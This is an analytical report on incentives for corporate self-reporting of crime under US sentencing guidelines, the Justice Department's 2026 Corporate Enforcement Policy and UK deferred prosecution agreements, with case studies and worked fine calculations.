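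The sentenced organizations are also unlike the large corporations that much of the policy is aimed at. About 70% had fewer than 50 employees, fewer than 5% were publicly traded, and the median fine was $100,000. Grilli and colleagues report that 89.6% had no compliance program, and they also suggest that lacking an effective one may contribute to prosecution. That may be right, but many small firms have no formal program and never face charges, so testing the idea would require a comparison with similar firms that prosecutors did not charge.

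The share of convicted organizations with some kind of compliance program was below 20% in every year before fiscal 2018 and rose to 58% in fiscal 2021. Only 11 organizations received credit for a program in the whole period, so most of these programs evidently brought no benefit at sentencing.

### Arlen's critique and the commission's reply

Arlen (2012), in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, argued that Chapter Eight gives companies, especially large ones, too little reason to police themselves, report offenses and cooperate. A company that reports a hidden crime gives up a good chance of paying nothing and faces certain punishment, and the reduction in its fine is too small to make up for that. Even a company with the lowest possible culpability score still has a conviction, and can lose government contracts or licenses worth far more than the fine.

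The worked example supports her point about the size of the discount. Without a program, the manufacturer pays $16 million to $22 million if it reports, and $22 million to $34 million if the authorities catch it and it then cooperates. If both fines fall at the same point in their ranges, reporting lowers the expected fine only when the chance of getting caught is above 65% to 73%. For a company with 5,000 employees, which would start with a score of 10, the threshold would be 71% to 77%.

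A program that satisfies the 2010 exception lowers the manufacturer's threshold to between 35% and 48%, which is still too high to cover well-hidden offenses that only the company could find. These calculations leave out lawsuits, legal fees and the effects of conviction. Lawsuits provoked by a report would raise the thresholds. The effects of conviction could raise or lower the thresholds, since they follow a sentence whether or not the company reported. They favor reporting only if the report persuades prosecutors not to seek a conviction, a reward the guidelines don't provide.

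Grilli and colleagues defend the guidelines by citing their influence outside the courtroom. In 1999 the Justice Department made the existence and adequacy of a compliance program a factor in deciding whether to charge a company, and prosecutors now rely on the criteria in §8B2.1 to judge such programs. In 2001 the Securities and Exchange Commission cited the culpability score as a source of guidance when it set out how it would credit self-policing and self-reporting. In 2010 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission modeled its own penalty rules on Chapter Eight, including the base penalty, culpability score and multipliers.

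The guidelines also influenced the duties of company directors. In its 1996 *Caremark* decision, Delaware's Court of Chancery considered whether directors could be personally liable for failing to act. It held that directors have a good-faith duty to see that their company has adequate information and reporting systems, and reasoned that any rational director would take the sentencing guidelines into account. This duty gives directors a reason to support internal monitoring even when the expected corporate fine is too low to justify it.

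Grilli and colleagues cite the rise in the number of compliance officers employed in the United States, from 198,000 in 2011 to 291,000 in 2021, as evidence of wider change. However, the official definition is broad and includes people who inspect and enforce compliance with licenses and permits, as well as those who monitor their own employers. A larger compliance staff also does not prove that a company finds more crime or reports what it finds.

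The reply addresses only part of Arlen's critique. The guidelines have supplied a widely used definition of a good compliance program, but their sentencing discounts do little to persuade a company to reveal a hidden offense. The chance of avoiding charges altogether is a stronger incentive. But prosecutors decide whether to charge a company using judgment rather than a points table, so a company investing in a compliance program can't calculate in advance how much leniency the program will bring.

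### What prosecutors ask about compliance programs and AI

The Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, first issued in 2017 and revised several times since, shows companies what prosecutors look for. Its three central questions are whether the compliance program is well designed, whether the company applies it earnestly and in good faith, and whether it works in practice. Grilli and colleagues trace these questions to the elements in §8B2.1.

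A revision in September 2024 added questions about artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies. Prosecutors ask how a company assesses AI's effect on its ability to comply with criminal law, and whether its wider risk management covers those risks. They also ask how it limits unintended consequences and prevents deliberate or reckless misuse, including by its own staff.

If a company uses AI in its business or its compliance program, prosecutors examine the controls that keep the technology reliable, lawful and confined to its intended purpose. They ask what standard of human decision-making the company measures the AI against, who is accountable for its use, and how employees learn to use it. They also ask how quickly the company can detect and correct AI decisions that conflict with the company's values.

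Under the revised guidance, prosecutors also compare the technology a company gives its compliance staff with the technology it uses to pursue business opportunities. A company that analyzes its customers with advanced software but checks its own payments by hand may have trouble showing that its compliance program is adequate.

These questions concern whether a company can obey the law while using new technology. They do not set a standard for how an AI developer should test its models for dangerous abilities that no law forbids.

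## When will the Justice Department decline to prosecute a company that reports itself?

The Corporate Enforcement Policy (CEP) of March 10, 2026 sets out when federal prosecutors promise not to charge a company. According to Mondaq's *DOJ Announces New Corporate Enforcement Policy With Broader Reach*, the policy applies in all 93 US Attorney's Offices and replaces the policies that individual parts of the department had written for themselves.

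### The three tracks

Under the Justice Department's corporate enforcement policy, prosecutors place each company on one of three tracks. The law firm Paul, Weiss quotes the policy's main terms in *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*.

| Track | Who qualifies | What the company gets |
|---|---|---|
| Part I: declination | A company that voluntarily self-disclosed, fully cooperated and promptly fixed the problem, with no aggravating circumstances | No charge and no criminal fine, but it must give up its profits and compensate victims |
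| Part II: near miss | A company that fully cooperated and fixed the problem, but misses Part I solely because its good-faith report didn't qualify or because of aggravating circumstances | Normally an NPA of less than three years, no monitor, and a fine 50% to 75% below the low end of the guidelines range |
| Part III: discretion | Any other company | Whatever form, length, conditions and penalty prosecutors choose |

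The department used to offer only a presumption that it would decline to prosecute. Prosecutors now "will decline" if a company meets the four conditions. National Law Review's *DOJ Announces First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* describes declining in these cases as effectively mandatory. On the second track, a company can lose the assurance of a non-prosecution agreement if its aggravating circumstances are multiple or particularly egregious.

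The third track includes companies that did not report themselves but cooperated after prosecutors found them. The Criminal Division's May 2025 version of the policy limited their discount to 50% of the guidelines fine, normally taken from the low end of the range if they fully cooperated and fixed the problem. According to A&O Shearman's *US DOJ Releases New Uniform Corporate Enforcement Policy*, the department kept its earlier guidance on these cases.

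### What counts as a voluntary self-disclosure

A report must meet five requirements, which the law firm Bracewell lists in *Horseshoes, Hand Grenades, and Voluntary Self-Disclosure*:

1. The company reports in good faith to the appropriate part of the Justice Department.
2. The department doesn't already know of the misconduct.
3. The company had no earlier obligation to disclose it to the department.
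4. The company reports before there is an imminent threat of disclosure or a government investigation.
5. The company reports within a reasonably prompt time after becoming aware of the misconduct, and can prove that it did.

A company can still qualify if it reports in good faith to the wrong part of the Justice Department. Reporting only to a regulator, a state government or a civil enforcement agency generally isn't enough, although Paul, Weiss notes that it may earn credit for cooperation or remediation. A manufacturer that reports a defect only to the product safety regulator has therefore not made a voluntary self-disclosure.

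The third requirement refers only to obligations to disclose to the Justice Department, so under its wording a duty to report to another agency doesn't disqualify a company. But the exclusion in the department's general charging principles is broader, so a company that already has to report under a regulation or a contract can't rely on the narrower wording.

A company whose employee reports an offense both internally and to the department can still qualify for a declined prosecution. The company must report the offense itself as soon as reasonably practicable, and no later than 120 days after the internal report.

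### Aggravating circumstances

Prosecutors consider the nature and seriousness of the offense, how egregious or widespread the misconduct was within the company, how much harm it did, and the company's criminal record. They may still decline to prosecute if the company's disclosure, cooperation and remediation outweigh these circumstances.

No set dollar amount or number of employees makes an offense too serious or too widespread for prosecutors to decline the case. A company deciding whether to report must guess how prosecutors will judge the offense, often before its own investigation has shown how far the misconduct spread.

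The list doesn't include senior managers' involvement, although that raises a company's fine under the sentencing guidelines. Prosecutors could still treat a crime led by the chief executive as egregious, but no rule in the CEP rules out a declination just because senior managers took part.

### Cooperation and remediation

A former official told the trade publication GIR that the Justice Department's new self-disclosure policy is essentially the Criminal Division's "word for word" (*DOJ adopts single self-disclosure policy, overrules other offices and units*). That earlier policy, the department's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (May 2025), defines full cooperation in detail.

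A company must disclose all relevant facts that aren't legally privileged, including facts about everyone involved, however senior. It must identify the source of each fact instead of giving a general narrative, and volunteer facts prosecutors haven't asked for. If it knows where prosecutors could find evidence it doesn't hold, it must tell them. It must also preserve documents, hand over those held abroad, provide translations on request, and make employees available for interviews, subject to their right not to incriminate themselves.

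Prosecutors may ask a company to delay its interviews to avoid interfering with their investigation, but they don't direct the internal inquiry. Every company starts with no cooperation credit and earns it step by step.

To remediate, the company must analyze the root causes of the misconduct, build an effective compliance and ethics program, and discipline those responsible, including supervisors who failed in their oversight. It must also keep proper business records, including by controlling the use of messaging apps that automatically delete messages. These standards did not change in 2026, according to Paul, Weiss.

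### What changed from the May 2025 version

| Subject | Criminal Division, May 2025 | Whole department, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Near-miss discount | 75% | 50% to 75% |
| Criminal record that counts | Similar misconduct resolved in the last five years | Any criminal resolution in the last five years, or an older one for similar misconduct |
| Where to report | The Criminal Division, or another office if the Criminal Division took part in the resolution | The appropriate part of the department |
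| Company's resources | The company had to prove that its finances limited its cooperation | Prosecutors consider its size, sophistication and finances |
| Reasons for cooperation credit | No requirement to explain | Prosecutors must explain the credit in the agreement |

Prosecutors must now try to gather the facts about a disclosure early and tell the company as soon as practicable whether it is eligible. This helps companies that have already reported, but a company still deciding whether to report gets no advance ruling.

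The wider discount range hurts near-miss companies by lowering the minimum reduction from 75% to 50%. But it also lets prosecutors distinguish between good and adequate cooperation, and a company's lawyers can argue for a reduction near the top of the range.

### What each track is worth

The manufacturer in the sentencing example saved $10 million by skipping tests that a government contract required. If it gets no credit for a compliance program, it would pay the following amounts under each track. The last row assumes that prosecutors start at the low end of the range and still apply the 50% limit.

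| What happens | Low end of fine range | Criminal fine | Fine plus $10m gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declination | Not applicable | None | $10m |
| Near miss: timely report, aggravating circumstances | $6m | $1.5m to $3m | $11.5m to $13m |
| Near miss: report too late | $12m | $3m to $6m | $13m to $16m |
| No report, but full cooperation and remediation once caught | $12m | $6m to $12m | $16m to $22m |

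The late reporter starts from $12 million because it also doesn't qualify for the self-reporting credit under the guidelines. If it receives the smallest near-miss discount, it pays $16 million, the same as a company that never reported but received the largest discount available to it. Reporting late then saves it no money, though it still normally gets an NPA without a monitor. Under the fixed discount of May 2025, the late reporter would have paid $3 million.

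The manufacturer must still pay $10 million if the department declines to prosecute. Reporting itself therefore lowers its expected payment, compared with waiting and cooperating if caught, only if the chance of getting caught exceeds a threshold of 45% to 63%. The threshold is this high partly because companies that wait can still get a discount. Without the discount, the guidelines fine would be $12 million to $24 million and the threshold would be 29% to 45%. These figures leave out legal fees, lawsuits and the value of avoiding a conviction.

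### The first cases

On March 17, 2026, a week after issuing the policy, the department first used it to decline prosecution of the medical device maker Balt SAS and its American subsidiary. According to National Law Review's *Firms May Avoid DOJ Prosecution With Voluntary Self-Reporting* (2026), an internal investigation had found that the company bribed a physician at a French hospital to secure purchases of its devices. Balt reported the bribery, disciplined individuals, strengthened its controls and gave up its gains.

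In June 2026, the department's National Security Division declined to prosecute the German engineering company Robert Bosch GmbH. According to the Department of Justice's *National Security Division Announces First Declination Under the Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, two Bosch subsidiaries exported more than $70 million of sensors and software to the Chinese company Huawei and its affiliates between September 2020 and September 2024 without the required US licenses. The products were made abroad, but a US export rule can cover foreign products made with American technology. Bosch's trade compliance staff were ill-equipped to advise on the rule, and the company missed several opportunities to stop the exports when outside firms pointed out that the rule might apply.

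Bosch gave up its pre-tax profit of $11.4 million and paid no criminal fine. The Commerce Department fined it $36.2 million in a parallel civil case and agreed to count part of the $11.4 million toward that fine. Bosch had disclosed the exports before finishing its internal investigation, according to Mondaq's *DOJ's National Security Division Issues First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy*.

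Campus Eye Management, an optometry practice in New Jersey, received a declination in July 2026. Law360's *DOJ Declines To Charge Optometry Group Under New Policy* calls it the first health care company to receive one under the CEP. A grand jury indicted the practice's founder, so misconduct at the top of a company evidently does not rule out a declination.

Extreme Networks, an American maker of networking equipment, reported its offense but did not receive a declination. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026) describes the case. Between March 2018 and March 2022, the company's Russian subsidiary filled 11 orders for a weapons manufacturer whose owner was under US sanctions. The manufacturer was a primary producer of anti-aircraft missile systems for the Russian army. A small group of employees in Russia hid the manufacturer's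 identity from Extreme's compliance staff.

Extreme received a whistleblower's report about parts of the scheme in April 2022 and investigated with outside lawyers. Several months later, it received further allegations and reopened the inquiry. In October 2022, an investigative journalist contacted the company with information suggesting that the employees had acted willfully. The company disclosed the matter to prosecutors a few days before the journalist's article appeared.

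Prosecutors decided that the report came too late because publication was imminent. They gave significant weight to the company's earlier efforts to investigate incomplete allegations and to its cooperation, including handing over nearly 400,000 documents. In October 2026 they announced a non-prosecution agreement with a fine of $487,861 and forfeiture of the same amount in proceeds. The law firm Ballard Spahr, in *DOJ Announces First ‘Near Miss’ Non-Prosecution Agreement Under Its Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026), notes that the company received a 50% reduction and admitted to multiple crimes. A 75% reduction would have cut the fine to about $244,000.

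The Treasury Department's sanctions office, by contrast, treated the same report as a voluntary disclosure and halved its base penalty, according to Legal 500's *Too Late For A Declination* (2026). The office settled for $1,529,685 and deducted the amount of the criminal fine. Extreme paid about $2.02 million in total.

Failing to get a declination may not have cost Extreme any money. With one, it would still have given up $487,861 in proceeds and owed the Treasury $1,529,685, also about $2.02 million in total. It would have paid less only if the Treasury had credited those proceeds, as the Commerce Department partly did for Bosch. The clearer consequences were that Extreme had to admit crimes and take on three years of reporting, cooperation and certification duties.

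### How the rules treat knowledge

The time limit for reporting starts when a company becomes aware of an offense, so a company that never looks for offenses can learn of one from an outsider years later, report it within days and qualify. But a company with better monitoring may hear a first rumor much earlier, spend months checking it and miss the deadline. The Criminal Division's 2025 text doesn't define how much a company must know before it counts as aware.

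Prosecutors try to reduce this problem by encouraging companies to report before they finish an internal investigation, or even before they begin one. Bosch did so successfully. Extreme might have qualified if it had reported during its first inquiry, when it had only incomplete allegations. But an early report may also alert prosecutors to a suspicion that proves false, or to an offense that is much larger than the company expected.

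A company can receive credit even if it didn't discover the offense on its own. In April 2025, under an earlier policy, prosecutors declined to charge Universities Space Research Association, which distributed flight control software for NASA. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Declines Prosecution of Company That Self-Disclosed Export Control Offenses*, an employee, Jonathan Soong, had exported software owned by the US Army to a Chinese university on a restricted list. The association investigated only after NASA asked about sales to Chinese buyers. Soong lied and fabricated evidence, then confessed when the association's lawyers confronted him. The association reported him within days. Soong received a 20-month prison sentence.

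The declination makes sense as a reward for reporting, because prosecutors learned of a crime that NASA's question had not fully exposed, and the association helped them convict the person who committed it. But a company with no monitoring could have earned the same declination by answering an outside inquiry honestly and quickly.

None of the four conditions requires a company to have had a compliance program before the offense. Remediation requires an effective program, but the company can build it afterward, as Bosch did in part by adding compliance staff and revising its procedures. A good earlier program can help a company on the third track, where prosecutors weigh all the usual charging factors. It can also help a company find an offense before a journalist or investigator does, which is often the only way to report early enough for a declination.

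### The Fraud Division's directive

On October 1, 2026, the department issued Directive 26-12 for its new National Fraud Enforcement Division. Law360's *DOJ Outlines New Corporate Fraud Enforcement Priorities* reports that prosecutors "must place great weight" on a new list of factors when they consider charges in corporate fraud cases. The factors include whether a case involves government programs, threats to national security, or immigration offenses.

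The directive leaves the CEP in place. According to MLex's *New US DOJ Fraud Division gets marching orders for corporate investigations*, it requires the division's prosecutors to follow the department's wider corporate enforcement policies. A company that meets all four conditions should therefore still receive a declination.

The two documents may be harder to reconcile when prosecutors look for aggravating circumstances. The manufacturer in the example falsified certificates under a government contract. A prosecutor who gives great weight to the government's involvement could decide that the offense is too serious for a declination and offer an NPA instead. The manufacturer would then owe a fine of $1.5 million to $3 million, even though it reported on time.

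A company may also face more than one group of prosecutors. Lawyers at Gibson Dunn warn in Law360's *What DOJ Fraud Division Rule Resolves, And What It Doesn't* that the new division's overlapping responsibilities could produce parallel investigations and differing views. The CEP sets the same rules for every group, but each can still judge for itself whether a report was prompt or an offense was egregious.

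### Criticisms and the department's answers

Defense lawyers object that too much still depends on prosecutors' judgment. In Mondaq's *Department Of Justice Releases Nationwide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, lawyers at Ballard Spahr wrote that the policy appeared to add no significant new incentive to report and that disclosure remained complicated and risky. They also questioned whether companies that reported would receive declinations. The 2026 cases partly answer that question, but they can't show how many companies reported and are still waiting for a decision, or how many decided not to report.

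The Extreme case partly supports the objection. Near-miss agreements are supposed to last less than three years, yet prosecutors imposed a three-year term. The difference is small, but the term is one of the few features of the second track that the policy fixes in advance.

The department argues that one set of rules for all its prosecutors makes outcomes more predictable. Matthew Galeotti, a former acting head of the Criminal Division, said that companies find it hard to use a policy with many variables, and that lawyers need to be able to tell clients what to expect. Early eligibility decisions and written reasons for cooperation credit serve the same purpose. The department still needs some discretion, because if every company that reported itself were guaranteed a declination, one that knowingly sold a lethal product would get one too.

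No judge has to approve a declination or an NPA, because prosecutors file no charge. A company that believes it earned a declination has no obvious way to get a court to order one, and a victim who thinks the terms are too generous has no hearing at which to oppose them.

The department relies instead on internal approval and publicity. Senior officials must approve each resolution in coordination with the Deputy Attorney General's office, and the department publishes every CEP declination. Outsiders can therefore compare cases such as Bosch and Extreme, which the department treated differently. But they see only the facts that prosecutors choose to publish, and the officials who approve a resolution work for the department that negotiated it.

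Critics of lenient corporate enforcement can point to Bosch, which exported restricted products for four years, missed repeated warnings and paid no criminal fine. If a company expects only to hand back its profits, the reward for reporting can weaken deterrence, as Admati and colleagues describe.

The department replies that the policy helps it pursue guilty individuals quickly, secure justice for victims and deter crime without unduly burdening businesses. When it announced the CEP, it also said it would seek appropriate penalties against companies that don't come forward. The prosecution of Soong and the indictment of Campus Eye's founder are consistent with its claim about pursuing individuals. Much of the deterrence for the company itself has to come from sources other than prosecution. Bosch's civil fine was more than three times its profit from the exports, but a company whose offense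 no civil regulator can punish may face no comparable penalty.

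## How do UK deferred prosecution agreements reward self-reporting?

British prosecutors can't offer a company the terms that Bosch received in the United States. According to *Corporate Self-Reporting* (2026), an article by BCL Solicitors, a law firm that defends companies, they can decline to charge a company but can't attach a penalty or other enforceable terms to that decision. They need a DPA approved by a judge to impose a penalty without a conviction. The main reward for self-reporting is an invitation to negotiate a DPA.

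### Who can get an agreement

Schedule 17 of the *Crime and Courts Act 2013* sets the rules for DPAs in England and Wales. Under the schedule, the power to offer them belongs to the Director of Public Prosecutions, who heads the Crown Prosecution Service, and the Director of the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which investigates and prosecutes serious fraud, bribery and corruption. Companies, partnerships and unincorporated associations can enter into a DPA, but individuals can't.

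The schedule lists the offenses a DPA can cover, including fraud, bribery, theft, false accounting, money laundering, tax evasion and breaches of sanctions or export controls. Ministers can add to the list, but only financial or economic crimes. The manufacturer in the earlier examples, which falsely certified that it had run tests, could seek a DPA for fraud. A firm that broke a product safety or pollution law could not get one for that offense.

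Prosecutors apply the two-stage test in the *Deferred Prosecution Agreements Code of Practice* (2014), issued jointly by the Crown Prosecution Service and the SFO. They first need enough evidence for a realistic prospect of conviction, or a reasonable suspicion and good grounds to expect that more investigation would produce that evidence. They must then decide that a DPA would serve the public interest better than prosecution. A prompt report and a proactive compliance program favor a DPA, while failing to report an offense within a reasonable time after it comes to light favors prosecution.

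### From invitation to expiry

A DPA goes through five steps:

1. The prosecutor sends a letter inviting the company to negotiate. No company has a right to this letter, and either side can withdraw later.
2. Before the parties settle the terms, a Crown Court judge considers in private whether a DPA is likely to be in the interests of justice and whether the proposed terms are fair, reasonable and proportionate. If the judge says no, the prosecutor can apply again.
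3. Once the parties have agreed the terms, the judge applies both tests again at a final hearing. Part of this hearing can also be private, but the judge must announce an approval and explain it in open court.
4. The prosecutor files the charge, which the law suspends immediately, and publishes the agreement, including a statement of facts, with the judge's reasons. A court can postpone publication to protect another trial.
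5. If the company keeps its promises until the agreement expires, the prosecutor drops the charge and can't bring it again, unless the company gave information during the negotiations that it knew or should have known was false or incomplete.

Judges deciding whether an agreement is in the interests of justice weigh the seriousness of the offense against the company's cooperation, its reforms, and the harm a conviction would do to innocent people. A change of management can be important.

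If the prosecutor believes that a company has broken the agreement, a judge decides whether it has on the balance of probabilities. The judge can ask the parties to agree on a remedy or end the DPA. If the DPA ends and the prosecutor revives the charge, the statement of facts counts as the company's formal admission, so the company will have conceded much of the case against it even though it did not have to admit guilt.

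Self-reporting also carries a risk if the talks fail. Schedule 17 restricts how prosecutors can use information against the party that supplied it. The restriction covers draft agreements and material created solely to prepare the DPA. It doesn't cover existing emails and accounts, or internal investigation reports and interview notes that the company handed over before negotiations began. A self-report comes before any invitation to negotiate, so prosecutors can use most of what it discloses against the company.

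### How judges set the penalty

Schedule 17 limits how far prosecutors can reduce the penalty for a company that reports itself, because the penalty must be broadly comparable to the fine a court would have imposed after a guilty plea. Under the sentencing guideline for corporate fraud, bribery and money laundering, a judge starts with a figure for harm, usually the gross profit from the offense, and multiplies it by a percentage that reflects the company's culpability. In the most serious category, the starting point is 300%, within a range of 250% to 400%. The company usually also gives up its profit and pays the prosecutor's costs.

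A defendant who pleads guilty at the earliest opportunity normally receives a discount of one third. Sir Brian Leveson, the judge who approved the first three DPAs, suggested a discount of 50% in a 2016 case involving a company that the court called XYZ. He reasoned that the company had admitted its offenses long before a charged defendant would have had the chance to plead guilty, and he wanted to encourage other companies to do the same.

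Leveson (2017) again allowed a 50% discount when he approved a DPA for the engineering company Rolls-Royce in *SFO v Rolls-Royce plc & anor*. He set the penalty before any discount at £478.2 million and the profits to be surrendered at £258.2 million. The table compares the result with two alternatives, assuming a court would have taken the same profits after a conviction.

| Outcome | Discount | Penalty | Penalty plus profits |
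|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction after a trial | None | £478.2m | £736.3m |
| Guilty plea at the earliest opportunity | One third | £318.8m | £576.9m |
| DPA | One half | £239.1m | £497.3m |

Rolls-Royce paid about 14% less under its deferred prosecution agreement than it would have paid after an early guilty plea with no further credit for cooperation. It also avoided a conviction.

### The SFO's offer to companies that report

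Under guidance published on April 24, 2025, the SFO will invite a company that promptly self-reports and fully cooperates to negotiate a DPA, unless exceptional circumstances apply. The previous guidance described a self-report only as a relevant consideration.

The Serious Fraud Office also set itself time limits, listed in *SFO sets out route for businesses to avoid prosecution*. It will contact the company within 48 business hours of a report, decide within six months whether to open an investigation, and conclude DPA negotiations within six months of sending an invitation. It has set no fixed limit for the investigation itself, but promises to finish it promptly.

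An update on October 13, 2026 loosened the last deadline, the six-month limit on negotiations. According to the current text of the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO Cooperation Guidance* (2025), the six months now start when the company accepts the invitation to negotiate, and the agency will meet the deadline "wherever possible."

The Serious Fraud Office (SFO) expects a company with direct evidence of an offense to report it soon after learning of the evidence. If the evidence is less clear, the company may investigate further first, but the SFO doesn't expect a full investigation. A report to another agency counts as self-reporting only if the company tells the SFO at the same time or immediately afterward.

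The SFO's 2025 offer is only to negotiate a deferred prosecution agreement, and the parties may fail to agree or the judge may refuse to approve the terms. Nick Ephgrave, the SFO's director at the time, called the offer "as good as a cast iron guarantee." Firth and Saugman (2025), in *UK Serious Fraud Office Issues New Self-Reporting and Corporate Cooperation Guidance*, disagreed because the SFO decides whether a report was prompt and cooperation was full, and it had not explained what would count as exceptional circumstances.

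To reduce this uncertainty, the October 2026 update lets a company's lawyers meet the SFO's Director of Legal Services, without having to name the company, before it decides whether to report. WilmerHale's *UK SFO Offers Companies Early Dialogue but the Self-Reporting Dilemma Remains* (2026) points out that anonymous talks will produce only vague reassurance unless the lawyers give details that may identify the company. The guidance doesn't explain how the SFO will treat what it learns in these talks, although its staff will pass a note of the contact to the Intelligence Division.

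### The route for companies that did not report

The SFO will also consider a DPA for a company that didn't report itself but gave "exemplary" cooperation. Examples of such cooperation in Regulation Tomorrow's *New co-operation guidance issued by the SFO* (2025) include preserving evidence held abroad, consulting the SFO before interviewing staff, and giving it a thorough analysis of the company's compliance program, including its flaws. Companies don't have to waive legal privilege, but the SFO treats a waiver as a sign of cooperation.

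When a company has not reported a suspected offense, the SFO considers whether it knew of the offense before the investigation began. A company that looked for offenses, found one and did not report it is therefore in a weaker position than one that never looked, which is a form of the knowledge penalty. A company that finds an offense and reports it promptly avoids this disadvantage but pays a DPA penalty that it might otherwise never have faced.

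Rolls-Royce used this second route before the SFO put it in the 2025 guidance. In early 2012, the SFO saw internet postings that raised concerns about the company's business in China and Indonesia, and asked it for information. Rolls-Royce then investigated itself, conducting 229 interviews and reviewing more than 250 relationships with agents and other intermediaries. It gave the SFO its interview records even though it believed they were privileged, and it disclosed corruption in other parts of its business that the SFO might not have found. By December 2016, it had spent £123 million on investigations, advice and negotiations.

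Rolls-Royce's offenses were grave. They involved seven countries and went back to 1989, and some implicated senior management. Under earlier leaders, the company had also decided not to report conduct it had known about since 2010. Leveson acknowledged that a company's failure to self-report would usually be highly relevant, but he agreed to treat Rolls-Royce like a company that had reported from the outset because its cooperation had exposed far more than might otherwise have come to light.

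Tony Lewis, a lawyer at Fieldfisher, warned in Solicitors Journal's *SFO secures largest corporate crime fine* that the agreement might be "the death knell for self-reporting."

The figures support his concern. A company that faces the same penalties and knows everything before the SFO does pays £497.3 million if it reports. If it expects to plead guilty when caught, reporting lowers its expected payment only if the chance of getting caught is above 86%. If it expects to cooperate well enough after being caught to earn the same DPA, reporting can never be cheaper than waiting. If reporting instead earned it a declination on US terms, it would pay only its profits of £258.2 million, and reporting would be cheaper than waiting for that DPA if the chance of getting caught were above 52%. These figures leave out legal costs, lawsuits and the value of avoiding a conviction.

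Leveson's decision also makes sense because Rolls-Royce would have had less reason to search its other businesses and disclose what it found if it had lost the full discount when the SFO first contacted it. The discount encourages companies already under investigation to search widely, but it does little to encourage companies that nobody suspects to look for offenses and report them.

Self-reporting mainly improves a company's chance of getting a DPA. The SFO has promised to invite companies that report and cooperate to negotiate one, whereas other companies must persuade it that their cooperation was exemplary. The value of this advantage depends on how likely the SFO is to find the offense and win a conviction. Graham McNulty, who became interim director in 2026, says the odds are getting worse for companies that stay silent. Mondaq's *SFO Sets Out Plans For More Proactive Enforcement*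 (2026) reports that the agency is building a system to combine intelligence from many sources. However, BCL's *What Is To Come From The SFO In 2026?* (2026) reports that the agency is again struggling to disclose evidence to defendants, a problem that had already caused one trial to collapse.

### The agreements so far

The SFO concluded 12 DPAs between 2014 and July 2021, which brought in £1.7 billion in penalties and surrendered profits, according to Mondaq's *SFO Announces Deferred Prosecution Agreement With Ultra Electronics* (2026). It did not conclude another until May 2026, when it reached its thirteenth, with the defense electronics company Ultra Electronics.

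Three of these agreements show how loosely the discount has followed self-reporting.

| Company | Judge's decision | How the case began | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| XYZ | July 2016 | Self-report | 50%, suggested in the preliminary ruling |
| Rolls-Royce | January 2017 | SFO inquiry after internet postings | 50% |
| Ultra Electronics | May 2026 | Self-report in 2018 | 45% |

Standard Bank reported itself before entering the UK's first deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) in 2015. The aircraft maker Airbus obtained a DPA in 2020 without self-reporting, as Rolls-Royce had before it.

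Ultra received a smaller discount than Rolls-Royce, even though Ultra had reported itself. In 2018 it told the SFO about suspected corruption in Algeria, and in 2021 the SFO invited it to negotiate. In July 2022, late in the negotiations, Ultra disclosed that its staff might also have been involved in bribery in Oman. It handed over the report of a 2015 internal investigation that had found no evidence of bribery there. The SFO did not accept Ultra's interpretation of that material and withdrew from the talks that November.

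A private equity firm, Advent, had bought Ultra in August 2022 and replaced its managers. According to the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures £10m from British defence supplier*, talks resumed only after the agency was satisfied that the new leaders were willing and able to negotiate in good faith. The judge, Mr Justice Hilliard, regarded Ultra as effectively a different entity from the one that had committed the offenses. He also considered the harm a prosecution might do to innocent employees and the UK defense industry.

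Ultra paid a penalty of about £10 million and £4.8 million in costs. It had made no profit from the contracts, so it had none to give up. According to Mondaq's *Ultra Electronics DPA* (2026), Ultra lost the last five percentage points of the discount, worth roughly £1 million, because it disclosed the Oman conduct late. The delay probably hurt the company more, since the case lasted eight years.

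Ultra's case shows that an earlier internal investigation can become a liability when a company later reports something else. Ultra investigated its Omani business in 2015 and cleared it, but prosecutors rejected that conclusion. When the company reported the Algerian conduct three years later, it still had the Omani report on file and did not mention it.

The agreement doesn't test the SFO's 2025 offer to self-reporters, because Ultra reported seven years earlier. The number of DPAs also doesn't measure how many companies are reporting now, since a report can take years to produce an agreement. McNulty said in June 2026 that he wanted more self-reports. Lawyers have suggested that companies are waiting to see whether the SFO has the resources to find their offenses.

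BCL Solicitors offer another explanation for the gap between 2021 and 2026. Companies that accepted DPAs paid large penalties and suffered damage to their reputations, while the individuals involved were almost always acquitted or never prosecuted. The firm argues that companies have little reason to report, or even to investigate, if a DPA is about as costly as a conviction and silence usually has no consequences. The firm represents companies in such cases and has an interest in more lenient terms, but the Rolls-Royce figures are consistent with its argument about cost.

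### A complete defense for good procedures

UK law also rewards companies for trying to prevent crime, whether or not they report anything. Under the Bribery Act 2010, a company is guilty of failing to prevent bribery if someone acting on its behalf pays a bribe to win or keep business for it. But it has a complete defense if it can show it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery.

A similar offense of failing to prevent fraud took effect on September 1, 2025. It applies to large organizations when an employee, agent or other associated person commits fraud intending to benefit the organization. The organization has a defense if it proves it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

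Good procedures are a defense to a charge of failing to prevent fraud or bribery, but not to a charge of committing it. Under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, a company can itself be guilty of either crime if a senior manager commits it while acting within their authority.

US law has no equivalent defense, and an effective compliance program only lowers the fine. In the earlier example of a junior employee's offense, the program reduced the fine by 83% to 92%, but the company was still convicted. The UK defense would prevent both the fine and the conviction.

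But the UK defense is all or nothing. A company with a 60% chance of proving that its procedures were adequate reduces its expected fine by 60%, and it must go to trial to find out. A program that falls short may get no credit at sentencing. Ultra had some anti-bribery policies, but they did not suit the risky countries where it worked, and staff easily avoided its controls. The judge gave it no reduction in culpability for these policies. Considering only the fine, the US credit would be worth more to many companies if they could rely on getting it, but US courts rarely grant it.

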